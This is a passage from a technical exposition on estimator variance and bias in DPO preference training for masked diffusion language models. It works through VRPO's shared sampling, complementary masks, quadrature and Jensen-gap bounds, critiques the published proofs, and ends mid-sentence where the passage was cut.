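The preference score combines four ELBO estimates, so its variance depends on how they vary together as well as on how much each one varies. VRPO uses separate draws for the preferred and the rejected response, which leaves four variances and two covariances:

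$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat s) = \beta^2 \sum_{y \in \{y_w,\,y_l\}} \Big[\mathrm{Var}\,\hat B_\theta(y) + \mathrm{Var}\,\hat B_{\text{ref}}(y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\hat B_\theta(y), \hat B_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)\Big]$$

If the policy and the reference model also use separate draws, both covariances are zero and the four variances add up. VRPO instead gives both models the same masked copies of each response. A heavily masked copy is hard for both models to fill in, so their estimates rise and fall together, and subtracting one from the other removes much of the noise.

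A single draw for the two-token response shows how large the effect can be. Suppose training has raised the network's probability for the correct first token from 0.6 to 0.66 when the second is visible, and for the correct second token from 0.8 to 0.84 when the first is visible. With both masked, the probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.55 for the first token and from 0.2 to 0.22 for the second.

| Tokens masked | Chance | Reference model | Policy | Difference |
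|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1/4 | −1.02 | −0.83 | 0.19 |
| Second only | 1/4 | −0.45 | −0.35 | 0.10 |
| Both | 1/2 | −2.30 | −2.11 | 0.19 |

The true difference between the two ELBOs is 0.17. The standard deviation of the estimated difference is 1.12 with separate draws, almost seven times the true difference, and 0.04 with a shared draw.

Sharing draws between the two models does not bias the score. Each model is still evaluated on noise levels and maskings from the correct distribution, so each ELBO estimate remains unbiased. Their difference is also unbiased, because the expected value of a difference is the difference of the expected values, whether or not the two quantities are independent. At the start of training, when the two models are identical, shared draws always give a score of exactly zero, whereas separate draws would give a random score.

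If all four estimates have the same variance *v*, and ρ is the correlation between the policy's and the reference model's estimates, the formula simplifies to

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat s) = 4\beta^2 v\,(1-\rho)$$

Sharing therefore multiplies the score variance by 1 − ρ. With β = 0.2 and *v* = 2.0, the variance is 0.32 for separate draws and 0.016 for shared draws with ρ = 0.95. Getting the same reduction without sharing would take 20 times as many draws.

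The reference model never changes, so its ELBO can be computed very accurately once, before training. This removes only the reference model's half of the noise. Sharing random samples between the two models removes more whenever the correlation between their ELBO estimates is above 0.5.

The factor 1 − ρ is exact only when the variances are equal. If the policy's estimates have a standard deviation 20% larger than the reference model's, even perfect correlation leaves 1.6% of the variance. The formula for optimally splitting the budget still applies with shared draws, because it holds for any quantity computed from a draw, including the difference between two models. *V*<sub>t</sub> and *V*<sub>y</sub> are then computed for that difference and are usually much smaller.

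VRPO's guarantee requires the policy's and reference model's ELBO estimates to be positively correlated across repeated draws for a single response. The better evidence for this comes from an ablation by Zhu and colleagues, in which sharing masks between the two models reduced the measured score variance about a thousandfold. That implies a correlation of about 0.999 if the variances are equal. They also measured the correlation directly by giving both models the same masked copies of 128 examples at several points in training, and it was above 0.999 throughout. But they appear to have calculated it across examples, and long responses have low ELBOs under both models, which alone produces a high correlation. If true ELBOs varied between examples with a standard deviation of 300 nats, and each estimate had independent noise of 5 nats, the correlation across examples would be 0.9997 even if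 sharing masks did not reduce the variance at all.

### Why "antithetic sampling" is a misleading name

Zhu and colleagues call this technique antithetic sampling and cite a handbook of Monte Carlo methods, but classical antithetic sampling does nearly the opposite. It averages two estimates of the same quantity, chosen so that when one is too high, the other tends to be too low. A common way to do this is to pair a random number *u* with 1 − *u*. If each estimate has variance *v* and their correlation is ρ, the average has variance *v*(1 + ρ)/2, so the method improves on two independent estimates only when ρ is negative.

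DPO subtracts the reference model's estimate from the policy's. If each estimate has variance *v* and their correlation is ρ, the variance of the difference is 2*v*(1 − ρ), so a negative correlation increases the noise. VRPO calls its technique antithetic sampling, but the established name is common random numbers. A developer who took VRPO's name literally might evaluate the policy at noise level *t* and the reference model at 1 − *t*. If this produced a correlation of −0.5, the score variance would be 50% higher than with independent draws.

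### Masking an exact number of tokens

Zhu and colleagues also reduce the noise by using the *L*/*l* form of the ELBO, which masks an exact number of tokens. The variance decomposition shows why this form needs far fewer draws than the 1/*t* form.

Consider a response of 100 tokens in which every masked token has a log-probability of −1. At *t* = 0.2, independent masking hides 20 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 4. Multiplied by the weight of 5, the summed log-probabilities average −100 with a standard deviation of 20. Masking exactly 20 tokens gives −100 every time. For a response of *L* such tokens, the random count adds a variance of *L*(1 − *t*)/*t*, which becomes very large as *t* approaches zero and disappears at *t* = 1. Rojas and colleagues measured a curve of the same general shape, with a peak near *t* = 0, a long stable stretch and a decline to zero.

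The noise from the random number of masked tokens is all in *V*<sub>y</sub>. If that number is exact, only the choice of which tokens to mask contributes to *V*<sub>y</sub>. Using the same draws for both models cancels only part of the count noise, even though both see the same number of masked tokens. For example, if the policy's log-probabilities are 0.02 per token higher than the reference model's, the random count at *t* = 0.2 still adds a standard deviation of 0.4 to a difference of 2.

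*V*<sub>t</sub> and *V*<sub>y</sub> are fixed only for a given way of drawing masks. Zhu and colleagues write that the data and the forward process determine both terms, which "cannot be reduced", but their own estimator has a smaller *V*<sub>y</sub> than the standard one, and other researchers have found ways to reduce both.

### Complementary masks

*DiffuCoder* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a true antithetic method, coupled-GRPO, to train a 7-billion-parameter diffusion model to write code. Coupled-GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that needs a separate likelihood estimate for each token of a response. With few draws, ordinary random masking may never mask some tokens, and those tokens then provide no training signal.

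Coupled-GRPO therefore draws masks in pairs. One mask hides a random set of tokens at level *t*, and its partner hides all the others at level 1 − *t*, so every token is masked in exactly one of the two. For a given token, one of the two contributions is always zero, and therefore so is their product. If each contribution has an expected value of *v*<sub>k</sub>, their covariance is 0 − *v*<sub>k</sub>², which is negative. With σ<sub>k</sub>² for the variance of one contribution, the variance of the average over *N* pairs is

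$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 - v_k^2}{2N} \quad\text{instead of}\quad \frac{\sigma_k^2}{2N}$$

The reduction is certain but may be modest. If *t* lies between 0.01 and 0.99 and the token is equally hard to predict at every level, the formula gives a reduction of 27%. If *t* can come arbitrarily close to zero, the 1/*t* weight makes σ<sub>k</sub>² infinite, and subtracting *v*<sub>k</sub>² makes no difference.

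The proof also covers only single tokens, whereas DPO needs the sum over the whole response. Complementary masks should usually help there too, because they pair a heavily masked copy, which has a low value, with a lightly masked one, which has a high value. If the average value changed linearly with *t*, the two errors would cancel exactly and *V*<sub>t</sub> would contribute nothing. The proof does not establish this for real responses. It also does not cover the full estimator used in training, which adds a third pass with every token masked and so no longer averages to the ELBO.

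Gong and colleagues compared complementary masks with the same number of independent ones, and with an estimator that masks the entire response. The figures are percentages of programming problems solved:

| Masks used in training | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench (full) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 72.0 | 65.2 | 75.1 | 61.9 | 35.7 |
| Fully masked | 66.5 | 59.1 | 77.0 | 65.1 | 38.0 |
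| Independent | 68.9 | 62.8 | 78.3 | 66.4 | 40.4 |
| Complementary | 73.2 | 68.3 | 78.6 | 67.5 | 40.4 |

Compared with independent masks, complementary masks add 4.3 and 5.5 points on the two versions of HumanEval, but at most 1.1 points on MBPP and nothing on BigCodeBench. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so 4.3 points is seven problems. Training rewards were also steadier with complementary masks, which the theory predicts more directly than it predicts higher benchmark scores.

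Zhu and colleagues suggest that this technique could complement VRPO. The two are compatible because complementary masks use negative correlation within one model's estimate, while shared draws use positive correlation between two models' estimates. A DPO implementation could give both models the same pair of complementary masks. The token-level proof would still hold for the difference between the models, because one contribution in each pair would still be zero. But the reduction in variance depends on the square of the average difference, which is small early in training.

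### Fixed noise levels

If most of the noise comes from choosing the noise level at random, one remedy is to fix the levels in advance. The ELBO is the area under a curve that gives the average value of a draw at each level *t*. Rojas and colleagues estimate this area with Gaussian quadrature, evaluating the curve at two or three fixed levels and adding the results with fixed weights. Gaussian quadrature sets the levels and weights so that *N* points give the exact area under any polynomial of degree up to 2*N* − 1. Each level gets one random masking, so *N* levels take the same compute as *N* ordinary draws.

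For the two-token response, the curve is a straight line from −0.73 at *t* = 0 to −2.30 at *t* = 1. At *t* = 0.5 it equals the ELBO, −1.52, so always evaluating at that level removes *V*<sub>t</sub> completely. Longer responses have more complicated curves. On their web texts, Rojas and colleagues found that the loss, which is the same curve with its sign reversed, rose smoothly and more steeply as *t* increased. This shape suits numerical integration.

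With *V*<sub>t</sub> = 6 and *V*<sub>y</sub> = 2, the average of three random draws has a variance of 2.67. The standard three-point rule uses levels of about 0.11, 0.50 and 0.89 with weights of 5/18, 8/18 and 5/18. If the masking variance is the same at all three levels, the rule's variance is 2 × (25 + 64 + 25)/324, or 0.70. The fixed levels are also well away from zero, where the 1/*t* weight causes the most trouble.

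The weighted sum is biased if the curve is not a polynomial of sufficiently low degree, and using more maskings cannot reduce this error. For a loss curve proportional to *t*<sup>4</sup> and an ELBO of −100 nats, the two-point rule gives −97.2, while the three-point rule is exact. In DPO, subtracting the reference model's estimate from the policy's would cancel most of this error if their curves had similar shapes. VRPO's techniques, by contrast, leave the score unbiased however the curves change.

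Rojas and colleagues split the mean squared error into a variance and a squared integration bias, and derive how quickly each falls as the number of integration points, *N*, grows. Their fastest rate for the variance, 1/*N*², requires the variance of the network's log-probabilities to shrink in proportion to 1/*N*. That is hard to justify, because *N* is a setting of the estimator and has no effect on the network's predictions. Even for the slower rate of 1/*N*, they assume that the expected number of masked tokens falls in proportion to *t*² as *t* approaches zero, but under independent masking this number is *Lt*.

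The measurements support fixed levels more strongly than the theory does. For each of 1,000 texts, Rojas and colleagues repeated every estimate 16 times and compared the results with an average of 1,024 random draws. Fixed levels gave smaller errors and lower variance than the same number of random draws, and most of the improvement came with two or three levels. They also trained four models on Countdown, changing only the ELBO estimator. Three fixed levels gave higher accuracy than random sampling that used more network evaluations. This comparison covers only one task, which they selected because their method had improved it most, and it tests reinforcement learning, not DPO.

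Exact-count masking is one of two changes that could improve the method for preference training. Rojas and colleagues define their estimator with each token masked independently, so at *t* = 0.11 a 100-token response has 11 masked tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. Fixing the count would remove that source of noise.

The other is stratified sampling, a textbook technique that divides the range of noise levels into *n* equal intervals and draws one random level from each. This spreads the levels evenly and keeps the estimate unbiased. If the curve is a straight line, the *V*<sub>t</sub> term falls from *V*<sub>t</sub>/*n* to *V*<sub>t</sub>/*n*³. With *V*<sub>t</sub> = 6 and four levels, it drops from 1.5 to 0.09. Stratified sampling also lets training reach every noise level over time, whereas fixed points concentrate it around the same two or three masking rates.

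### Sharing noise levels between the two responses

VRPO uses the same draws across models but separate draws for the preferred and rejected responses. The preprint's analysis assumes independent sampling, and its formula for the score variance has no covariance term between the two responses. They cannot meaningfully share a mask, because they have different words and usually different lengths, but they can share a noise level, so that each draw masks the same fraction of tokens in both.

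This would cost nothing and, by the same argument as before, leave the score unbiased. Its effect on the noise is less obvious. Let *d*<sub>w</sub>(*t*) be the policy's average value minus the reference model's at level *t* for the preferred response, and *d*<sub>l</sub>(*t*) the same for the rejected one. If the two responses share *n*<sub>t</sub> levels but have independent masks, the score variance changes by

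$$-\frac{2\beta^2}{n_t}\,\mathrm{Cov}_t\big(d_w(t),\, d_l(t)\big)$$

The noise falls if the two differences tend to rise and fall together as the noise level changes, and grows if they move in opposite directions. Every response is harder to predict when more of it is masked, but sharing draws with the reference model has already removed most of that common pattern. The remaining variation comes from training. DPO raises the likelihood of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, so the two differences may move in opposite directions.

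Suppose training has changed the network's predictions most at high noise levels, so that *d*<sub>w</sub> = 4*t* and *d*<sub>l</sub> = −4*t*. With one level per response and no masking noise, the difference *d*<sub>w</sub> − *d*<sub>l</sub> has a variance of 2.67 if the two responses use separate levels. If they share a level, the variance doubles to 5.33, because both errors push the score in the same direction. If training has instead lowered the values for both responses, with *d*<sub>w</sub> = −2*t* and *d*<sub>l</sub> = −6*t*, sharing a level reduces the variance from 3.33 to 1.33.

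Zhu and colleagues ran one test in which both responses had the same noise level, but they fixed it at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. This makes *V*<sub>t</sub> and the covariance between the responses zero, so the test measures only masking noise. A direct test would compute the score variance for the same pairs twice on a partly trained model, once with shared random levels and once with separate ones. It would need to be repeated during training, because the covariance starts at zero and could change sign as the policy moves away from the reference model.

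## How noise in the score biases the loss

The estimated preference score is correct on average, but the loss computed from it is too high on average. Suppose the true score is 0, which gives a loss of 0.693, and sampling noise moves the estimate to −1 or 1 with equal probability. The low estimate raises the loss by 0.620 to 1.313, while the high one lowers it by only 0.380 to 0.313. The average loss is therefore 0.813, so the nonlinearity bias is 0.120.

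By Jensen's inequality, which also underlies the usual DPO loss for image diffusion models, any noise that leaves the average score correct has this effect. Let *f*(*u*) = −log σ(*u*) be the loss at a score of *u*. Its slope and curvature are

$$f'(u) = -\sigma(-u), \qquad f''(u) = \sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$$

The curvature is positive everywhere, so the curve lies above each of its tangents. For the tangent at the true score *s*, this means

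$$f(\hat s) \;\ge\; f(s) + f'(s)\,(\hat s - s)$$

Because *f* is strictly convex and ŝ − *s* averages to zero over draws, E[*f*(ŝ)] ≥ *f*(*s*), with equality only if the estimate does not vary. The bias has the same sign for every pair, so averaging the loss over a batch does not cancel it.

### How large the bias is

A tangent ignores the curvature of the loss. Adding the next term of the Taylor series gives

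$$f(\hat s) \approx f(s) + f'(s)(\hat s - s) + \tfrac12 f''(s)(\hat s - s)^2$$

Averaging over draws removes the linear term and turns the squared error into the score variance:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(\hat s)] - f(s) \;\approx\; \tfrac12\,\sigma(s)\,\sigma(-s)\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)$$

The example in the first section had a score of 0.7 and noise of ±0.8, so the score variance was 0.64. The formula gives a bias of ½ × 0.668 × 0.332 × 0.64 = 0.071, and the exact bias was 0.070.

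The product σ(*s*)σ(−*s*) is largest at a score of 0, where it is ¼, and falls to 0.045 at a score of 3. For a score variance of 1, the approximate bias therefore drops from 0.125 to 0.023 as the policy learns to separate a pair. The loss drops faster, from 0.693 to 0.049, so the bias grows from less than a fifth of the loss to almost half of it. With shared draws, the bias is zero at the start of training because the estimated score is always zero then.

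The approximation gets worse as the noise grows. For a true score of 0 and normally distributed noise, numerical integration gives the following values:

| Score variance | Approximate bias | Exact bias | Mean plug-in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.113 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 1.07 |
| 25 | 3.13 | 1.43 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 3.36 | 4.05 |

At a variance of 1, the bias is about 0.11 and the approximation is 11% too high. At a variance of 100, the approximation is almost four times the true bias, because it uses the curvature at the true score everywhere, while the loss curve straightens out on both sides. The loss is close to −*u* for a very negative score *u* and close to zero for a very positive one.

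When the noise is very large, nearly all estimates fall on one of these straight parts, and the loss is roughly max(0, −ŝ). Half of the estimates then contribute almost nothing, while the other half contribute their own size. If the noise has standard deviation τ, the mean loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(\hat s)] \;\approx\; \frac{\tau}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \;\approx\; 0.40\,\tau$$

In this range, the mean loss grows in proportion to the standard deviation, so quadrupling the variance only doubles the loss. The mean loss of 4 in the last row of the table comes entirely from noise around a score of 0, although a loss that high would normally suggest that the policy strongly favours the rejected responses, with scores around −4. With four draws per ELBO and no sharing between the models, Zhu and colleagues measured an even larger score variance of about 2,200, or a standard deviation of about 47. A pair with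 a true score of 0 and normal noise of that size would have a mean loss of about 19.

Higher moments of the noise improve the approximation at moderate variances. *Tight Bounds for Jensen's Gap with Applications to Variational Inference* (2025) uses higher-order Taylor expansions to tighten general bounds on the difference in Jensen's inequality. For the DPO loss at a score of 0, the next term gives

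$$\tfrac18\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat s) - \tfrac{1}{192}\,\mathbb{E}[\hat s^4] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[f(\hat s)] - \log 2 \;\le\; \tfrac18\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)$$

If the noise is normal with a variance of 1, its fourth moment is 3, so the bias lies between 0.109 and 0.125. The lower limit soon becomes useless as the variance grows, and at a variance of 25 it is negative.

### VRPO's bounds

Zhu and colleagues built VRPO on a theorem that limits both the error and the variance of the plug-in loss for a fixed pair:

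$$\mathbb{E}\big|f(\hat s) - f(s)\big| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}\big(f(\hat s)\big) \le 4\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)$$

The proof uses only the fact that the slope of the loss is at most 1 in absolute value, so the error in the loss is no larger than the error in the score. The average size of the score error is at most its standard deviation, which gives the first inequality.

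For the second, they write the deviation of the plug-in loss from its own mean as the sum of two parts:

$$f(\hat s) - \mathbb{E}[f(\hat s)] = \big(f(\hat s) - f(s)\big) + \big(f(s) - \mathbb{E}[f(\hat s)]\big)$$

The square of a sum *a* + *b* is at most 2*a*² + 2*b*². The averages of *a*² and *b*² are each at most the score variance, so the average of (*a* + *b*)² is at most four times the score variance.

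The theorem is correct, but Zhu and colleagues describe its first inequality as a bound on the bias, when the left-hand side is the mean absolute error. The mean absolute error counts errors in both directions as positive, whereas in the bias they can cancel. A bound on the mean absolute error is also a bound on the bias, which is never larger, but it may be very loose. In the opening example, the errors are +0.620 and −0.380, so the mean absolute error is 0.500 and the bias is 0.120, while the theorem's bound is 1.

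Their toy experiment measures the actual nonlinearity bias. They drew 1,000 values from a normal distribution with mean zero at each of ten variances from 0.1 to 1.0, applied log σ, and compared the average with log σ(0). They write that the curves "align well with Theorem 1", but the bias and the bound agree only in that both increase with the variance. Over that range the exact bias rises ninefold, from 0.012 to 0.113, nearly in proportion to the variance, while the theorem's bound only triples, from 0.32 to 1.

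### Sharper bounds

The loss also has limited curvature, and this gives a much smaller limit on the bias. Taylor's theorem makes the quadratic approximation exact if the curvature is taken at some point *c* between *s* and ŝ:

$$f(\hat s) = f(s) + f'(s)(\hat s - s) + \tfrac12 f''(c)\,(\hat s - s)^2$$

The point *c* changes with the draw, but the curvature never exceeds ¼. Averaging over draws therefore gives

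$$0 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[f(\hat s)] - f(s) \;\le\; \tfrac18\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)$$

This holds for noise of any shape, as long as its variance is finite. It is a special case of a result in *Sharpening Jensen's Inequality* (Liao and Berg, 2017), which bounds the bias between half the smallest curvature and half the largest, each multiplied by the variance. The lower limit adds nothing to Jensen's inequality here, because the curvature of the DPO loss approaches zero at extreme scores. Zhu and colleagues prove in an appendix that the slope of log σ changes at a rate of at most ¼, which is enough to derive the upper limit, but they use this only for their gradient bounds.

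With one masking per noise level, the score variance is proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the sampling budget. The limit on the bias then also falls as 1/*n*, whereas VRPO's bound falls as 1/√*n*. The following table assumes a true score of 0 and normal noise with a variance of 1 for a single draw:

| Draws | VRPO's bound | Mean absolute error | One eighth of the variance | Exact bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
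| 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.125 | 0.113 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.031 | 0.030 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.0078 | 0.0078 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.0013 | 0.0012 |

Cutting the bias to a tenth takes about 10 times as many draws, rather than the 100 times as many that a developer would expect from VRPO's bound. At 100 draws, the bound is 80 times the actual bias.

The limit of one eighth of the variance is loose for very noisy scores, and it exceeds VRPO's limit once the variance is above 64. A different argument gives a smaller limit whenever the variance is above 16. An estimate that is too high can only lower the loss, and one that is too low raises it by at most the size of the error. Because the errors average to zero, the negative ones contribute half the mean absolute error of the score. The bias is therefore at most half the standard deviation, which is half of VRPO's limit. With a variance of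 100, this limit is 5, and the exact bias for normal noise is 3.36.

Liao and Berg also give a tighter limit that depends on the true score. Applied to the DPO loss, their formula reaches its maximum when the estimate equals −*s*, and the result is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(\hat s)] - f(s) \;\le\; \frac{2\sigma(s) - 1}{4s}\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)$$

At a score of 3, the factor is 0.075 instead of 0.125, which is still more than three times the 0.023 in the quadratic approximation. Rare large errors can account for most of that difference. Suppose the true score is 3, but 5% of estimates fall to −3 and the rest are 3.32, which keeps the average correct. The variance is 1.89 and the bias is 0.138, close to the limit of 0.143, while the quadratic approximation gives only 0.043. If the noise has a long tail towards low scores, estimating the bias from the score variance alone can therefore give far too low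 a value on pairs that the policy already separates well.

The factor of 4 in VRPO's bound on the loss variance is unnecessary too. The variance of any quantity is its mean squared distance from its own average, and no other reference point gives a smaller value. Measuring the distance from *f*(*s*) instead gives

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f(\hat s)\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[(f(\hat s) - f(s))^2\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat s - s)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(\hat s)$$

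The loss variance is therefore at most the score variance. No constant factor below 1 would give a bound that holds for every pair, because the loss has a slope close to −1 when the score is very negative, so it varies almost as much as the score.

### What VRPO's tightness analysis proves

In the version presented at the Association for Computational Linguistics, Zhu and colleagues added an analysis of whether their bounds are tight, meaning whether the true errors are of the same order as the limits. They replace the loss by its tangent at the true score, so that the error in the loss becomes the slope times the error in the score. If the noise has finite kurtosis κ, a measure of how heavy its tails are, they show that

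$$\frac{0.286}{\kappa}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}|\hat s - s| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)}$$

Multiplying the score's mean absolute error by the size of the loss's slope gives the approximate mean absolute error of the loss, which therefore scales with the standard deviation of the score. The lower limit has the right scaling but is loose. For normal noise, which has a kurtosis of 3, it gives a mean absolute error of 0.095 standard deviations, while the actual value is 0.80.

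Zhu and colleagues state this as a result about "the bias", but it cannot be one, because their analysis discards the squared term of the Taylor series, where the nonlinearity bias first appears. In the linear approximation that remains, errors in the score average out exactly, so this bias is zero. The analysis therefore shows that the mean absolute error falls no faster than 1/√*n*. It provides no evidence that the bias falls that slowly, and the bound on the bias of one eighth of the variance rules that out.

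Their second tightness result concerns the variance of the loss. To the same order of approximation, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f(\hat s)\big) \;\approx\; \sigma(-s)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)$$

This confirms that the loss variance is proportional to the score variance when the noise is small, but the factor of 4 in VRPO's bound is loose. At a score of 0 the squared slope is ¼, so the bound is 16 times too large. At a score of 3 it is almost 1,800 times too large.

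The preprint's first lemma concerns the nonlinearity bias but contains a sign error. The loss is −log σ, but the lemma omits the minus sign and gives the bias as the expected value of log σ(ŝ) − log σ(*s*). By Jensen's inequality, the bias is never negative, so the lemma's expression is never positive. The preprint's theorem states that this expression is at most the average standard deviation of the score, which is trivially true because a standard deviation cannot be negative. However, the proof bounds the absolute value of the difference, so the same bound holds once the sign is corrected. The published version drops the lemma and states the bound for the absolute error directly, but keeps the word "bias".

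### Nested Monte Carlo

This kind of calculation is called nested Monte Carlo. It takes an outer average over one set of random samples, where each term applies a nonlinear function to an inner average over another set. In DPO, the outer samples are the preference pairs, the inner samples are the draws, and the function is −log σ. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2017) analyses when such estimates converge and how fast. It proves that a strictly convex function of a noisy but unbiased inner estimate is too high on average, which is the result derived above for DPO.

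Their experiments also show that if the number of inner samples stays fixed, the estimate converges to the wrong value as the number of outer samples grows. For example, suppose every pair has a true score of 0 and a score variance of 0.25. The noise in one pair's loss then has a standard deviation of about 0.25. Averaging over a batch of 64 pairs, the size used for LLaDA 1.5, reduces this to 0.031, about the same as the bias of 0.030. Averaging over all 350,000 training pairs reduces it to 0.0004 but leaves the bias at 0.030.

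Rainforth and colleagues derive two rates for the mean squared error, with *N*<sub>0</sub> outer samples and *N*<sub>1</sub> inner samples for each:

| What is known about the function | Mean squared error | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Limited slope | order 1/*N*<sub>0</sub> + 1/*N*<sub>1</sub> | order 1/√*N*<sub>1</sub> |
| Limited curvature as well | order 1/*N*<sub>0</sub> + 1/*N*<sub>1</sub>² | order 1/*N*<sub>1</sub> |

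VRPO's theorem uses only the slope, so it gives the slower rate for the bias. In the second case, the bias is at most *C*ς²/(2*N*<sub>1</sub>), where *C* is the largest curvature and ς² is the variance of a single inner sample. For the DPO loss *C* is ¼, so the bias is again at most one eighth of the score variance.

The bias can shrink at the slower rate when a function has a kink. The hinge function max(0, −*u*) has the same maximum slope as the DPO loss but a kink at zero. When the true score is 0 and the noise is normal, its bias is 0.40 standard deviations, however small the noise is. At a standard deviation of 0.1, the bias is 0.040 for the hinge function and 0.0012 for the DPO loss. An argument that uses only the maximum slope therefore can't prove the faster rate for the DPO loss, because the same argument would apply to the hinge function.

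The two rates also imply different ways to divide a fixed amount of compute between pairs and draws. If the total number of draws is *T* = *N*<sub>0</sub>*N*<sub>1</sub>, the two errors balance under the faster rate when *N*<sub>0</sub> grows in proportion to *N*<sub>1</sub>². Eight times the compute would then allow four times as many pairs and twice as many draws for each. Under the slower rate, both would increase by a factor of about 2.8. This rule minimises the error in the estimated loss but ignores the work of collecting and labelling new preference pairs.

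Curvature also matters when the goal is to minimise the loss and not just to estimate it. Hu, Chen and He (2019), in *Sample Complexity of Sample Average Approximation for Conditional Stochastic Optimization*, studied problems with this structure, where the distribution of the inner samples depends on the outer sample, as maskings depend on the response. For a model with *d* parameters, the total number of samples needed to guarantee a loss within ε of the best possible is of order *d*/ε⁴ if only the slopes are limited, and *d*/ε³ if the outer function's curvature is limited too. With limited curvature, halving ε therefore takes 8 times as many samples instead of 16. In ordinary stochastic optimisation, which has no inner average, limited curvature makes no such difference.

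Hu and colleagues' guarantee applies to the global minimum of a loss computed from one fixed set of samples. DPO training draws new samples at each step and does not find a global minimum, so their sample counts do not predict how many samples a training run needs. The nonlinearity bias can affect training because it depends on the score and its variance, which both change as the policy moves away from the reference model. A bias that was the same for every policy would have no effect, because adding a constant to the loss does not change which policy minimises it.

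## What the errors do to gradients and training

A training step uses the gradient of the loss, so the nonlinearity bias matters only if it changes that gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient of the plug-in loss for one pair is

$$\nabla f(\hat s) = -\,\sigma(-\hat s)\,\nabla \hat s, \qquad \nabla \hat s = \beta\big[\nabla \hat B_\theta(y_w) - \nabla \hat B_\theta(y_l)\big]$$

∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. The weight σ(−ŝ) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the pair counts. It shrinks as the score rises, so pairs that the policy already separates well contribute little. ∇ŝ is the direction in parameter space that raises the estimated score fastest. The reference model affects the weight but not the direction, because its parameters are frozen.

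### Two sources of bias

With exact ELBOs, the gradient would be −σ(−s)∇*s*. The estimated direction is correct on average, but the gradient multiplies it by a weight computed from the same draws. The mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance, so the bias has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(\hat s)] - \nabla f(s) = -\big(\mathbb{E}[\sigma(-\hat s)] - \sigma(-s)\big)\nabla s \;-\; \mathrm{Cov}\big(\sigma(-\hat s),\, \nabla\hat s\big)$$

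The first part is the error in the average weight. Plotted against the score, the weight curves upwards where the score is positive and downwards where it is negative, so small noise makes the average weight too high for pairs with a positive score and too low for pairs with a negative one. At a score of exactly 0, symmetric noise doesn't change the average.

The second part arises if draws that give a low score also tend to give an unusual gradient direction. Low scores get large weights, so these draws influence the average gradient more than they should.

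The numerical example uses a network with a single parameter, a true score of 0.7 and a true slope of 1. With equal probability, noise either raises the score by 0.8 and the slope by 0.2 or lowers both by the same amounts. The second column of results assumes that taking four times as many draws halves both deviations.

| | Score ±0.8, slope ±0.2 | Score ±0.4, slope ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Part from the average weight | −0.022 | −0.006 |
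| Part from the covariance | 0.034 | 0.009 |
| Gradient bias | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Mean absolute error of the gradient | 0.101 | 0.054 |
| Bound on the bias from the weight's slope and curvature | 0.071 | 0.018 |
| VRPO's bound | 0.44 | 0.22 |

The exact gradient is −0.332, so the bias is about 4% of it in the first case and 1% in the second. Both parts fall to roughly a quarter when the number of draws quadruples.

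This 1/*n* rate holds in general if each noise level has one masking. The curvature of the weight never exceeds 0.097, so the error in the average weight is at most 0.049 times the score variance. The slope of the weight never exceeds ¼, which limits the covariance. Together these give

$$\big\|\text{gradient bias}\big\| \;\le\; 0.049\,\|\nabla s\|\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat s) \;+\; \tfrac14\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)\,\mathrm{Var}(\nabla\hat s)}$$

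where Var(∇ŝ) is the sum of the variances of the direction's components. Both variances are proportional to 1/*n*, and so is the square root of their product.

### VRPO's gradient bounds

Zhu and colleagues derive two bounds on the gradient, corresponding to their two bounds on the loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\big\|\nabla f(\hat s) - \nabla f(s)\big\| \;\le\; \tfrac{C}{4}\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)} + \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\nabla\hat s)}$$

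$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\nabla f(\hat s)\big) \;\le\; \tfrac{C^2}{8}\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat s) + \mathrm{Var}(\nabla\hat s)$$

The analysis assumes that the length of ∇ŝ never exceeds some constant *C*. The *L*/*l* form of the ELBO satisfies this if the gradient of each token's log-probability is bounded. The 1/*t* form does not, because its weight grows without limit as *t* approaches zero.

As with the loss, the first inequality bounds the mean size of the error, so the bound falls only as 1/√*n* and is loose for the bias. If the weight were constant, noise in the direction would average out and cause no bias, but it would still contribute in full to the mean size of the error.

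The printed proof of the second inequality has a gap. It writes the deviation of the gradient from its mean as the sum of three vectors:

- **a**, the error in the weight times the estimated direction
- **b**, the correct weight times the error in the direction
- **c**, a constant that makes the total average zero

The proof then bounds the mean squared length of the sum by the sum of the three mean squared lengths. Squaring a sum also produces cross terms, which the proof omits. Two of them can be omitted safely, because the one between **b** and **c** averages to zero and the one between **a** and **c** is never positive. But the cross term between **a** and **b** can be positive if the errors in weight and direction reinforce each other.

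The repair uses the fact that the squared length of **a** + **b** is at most twice the squared length of **a** plus twice that of **b**. This gives

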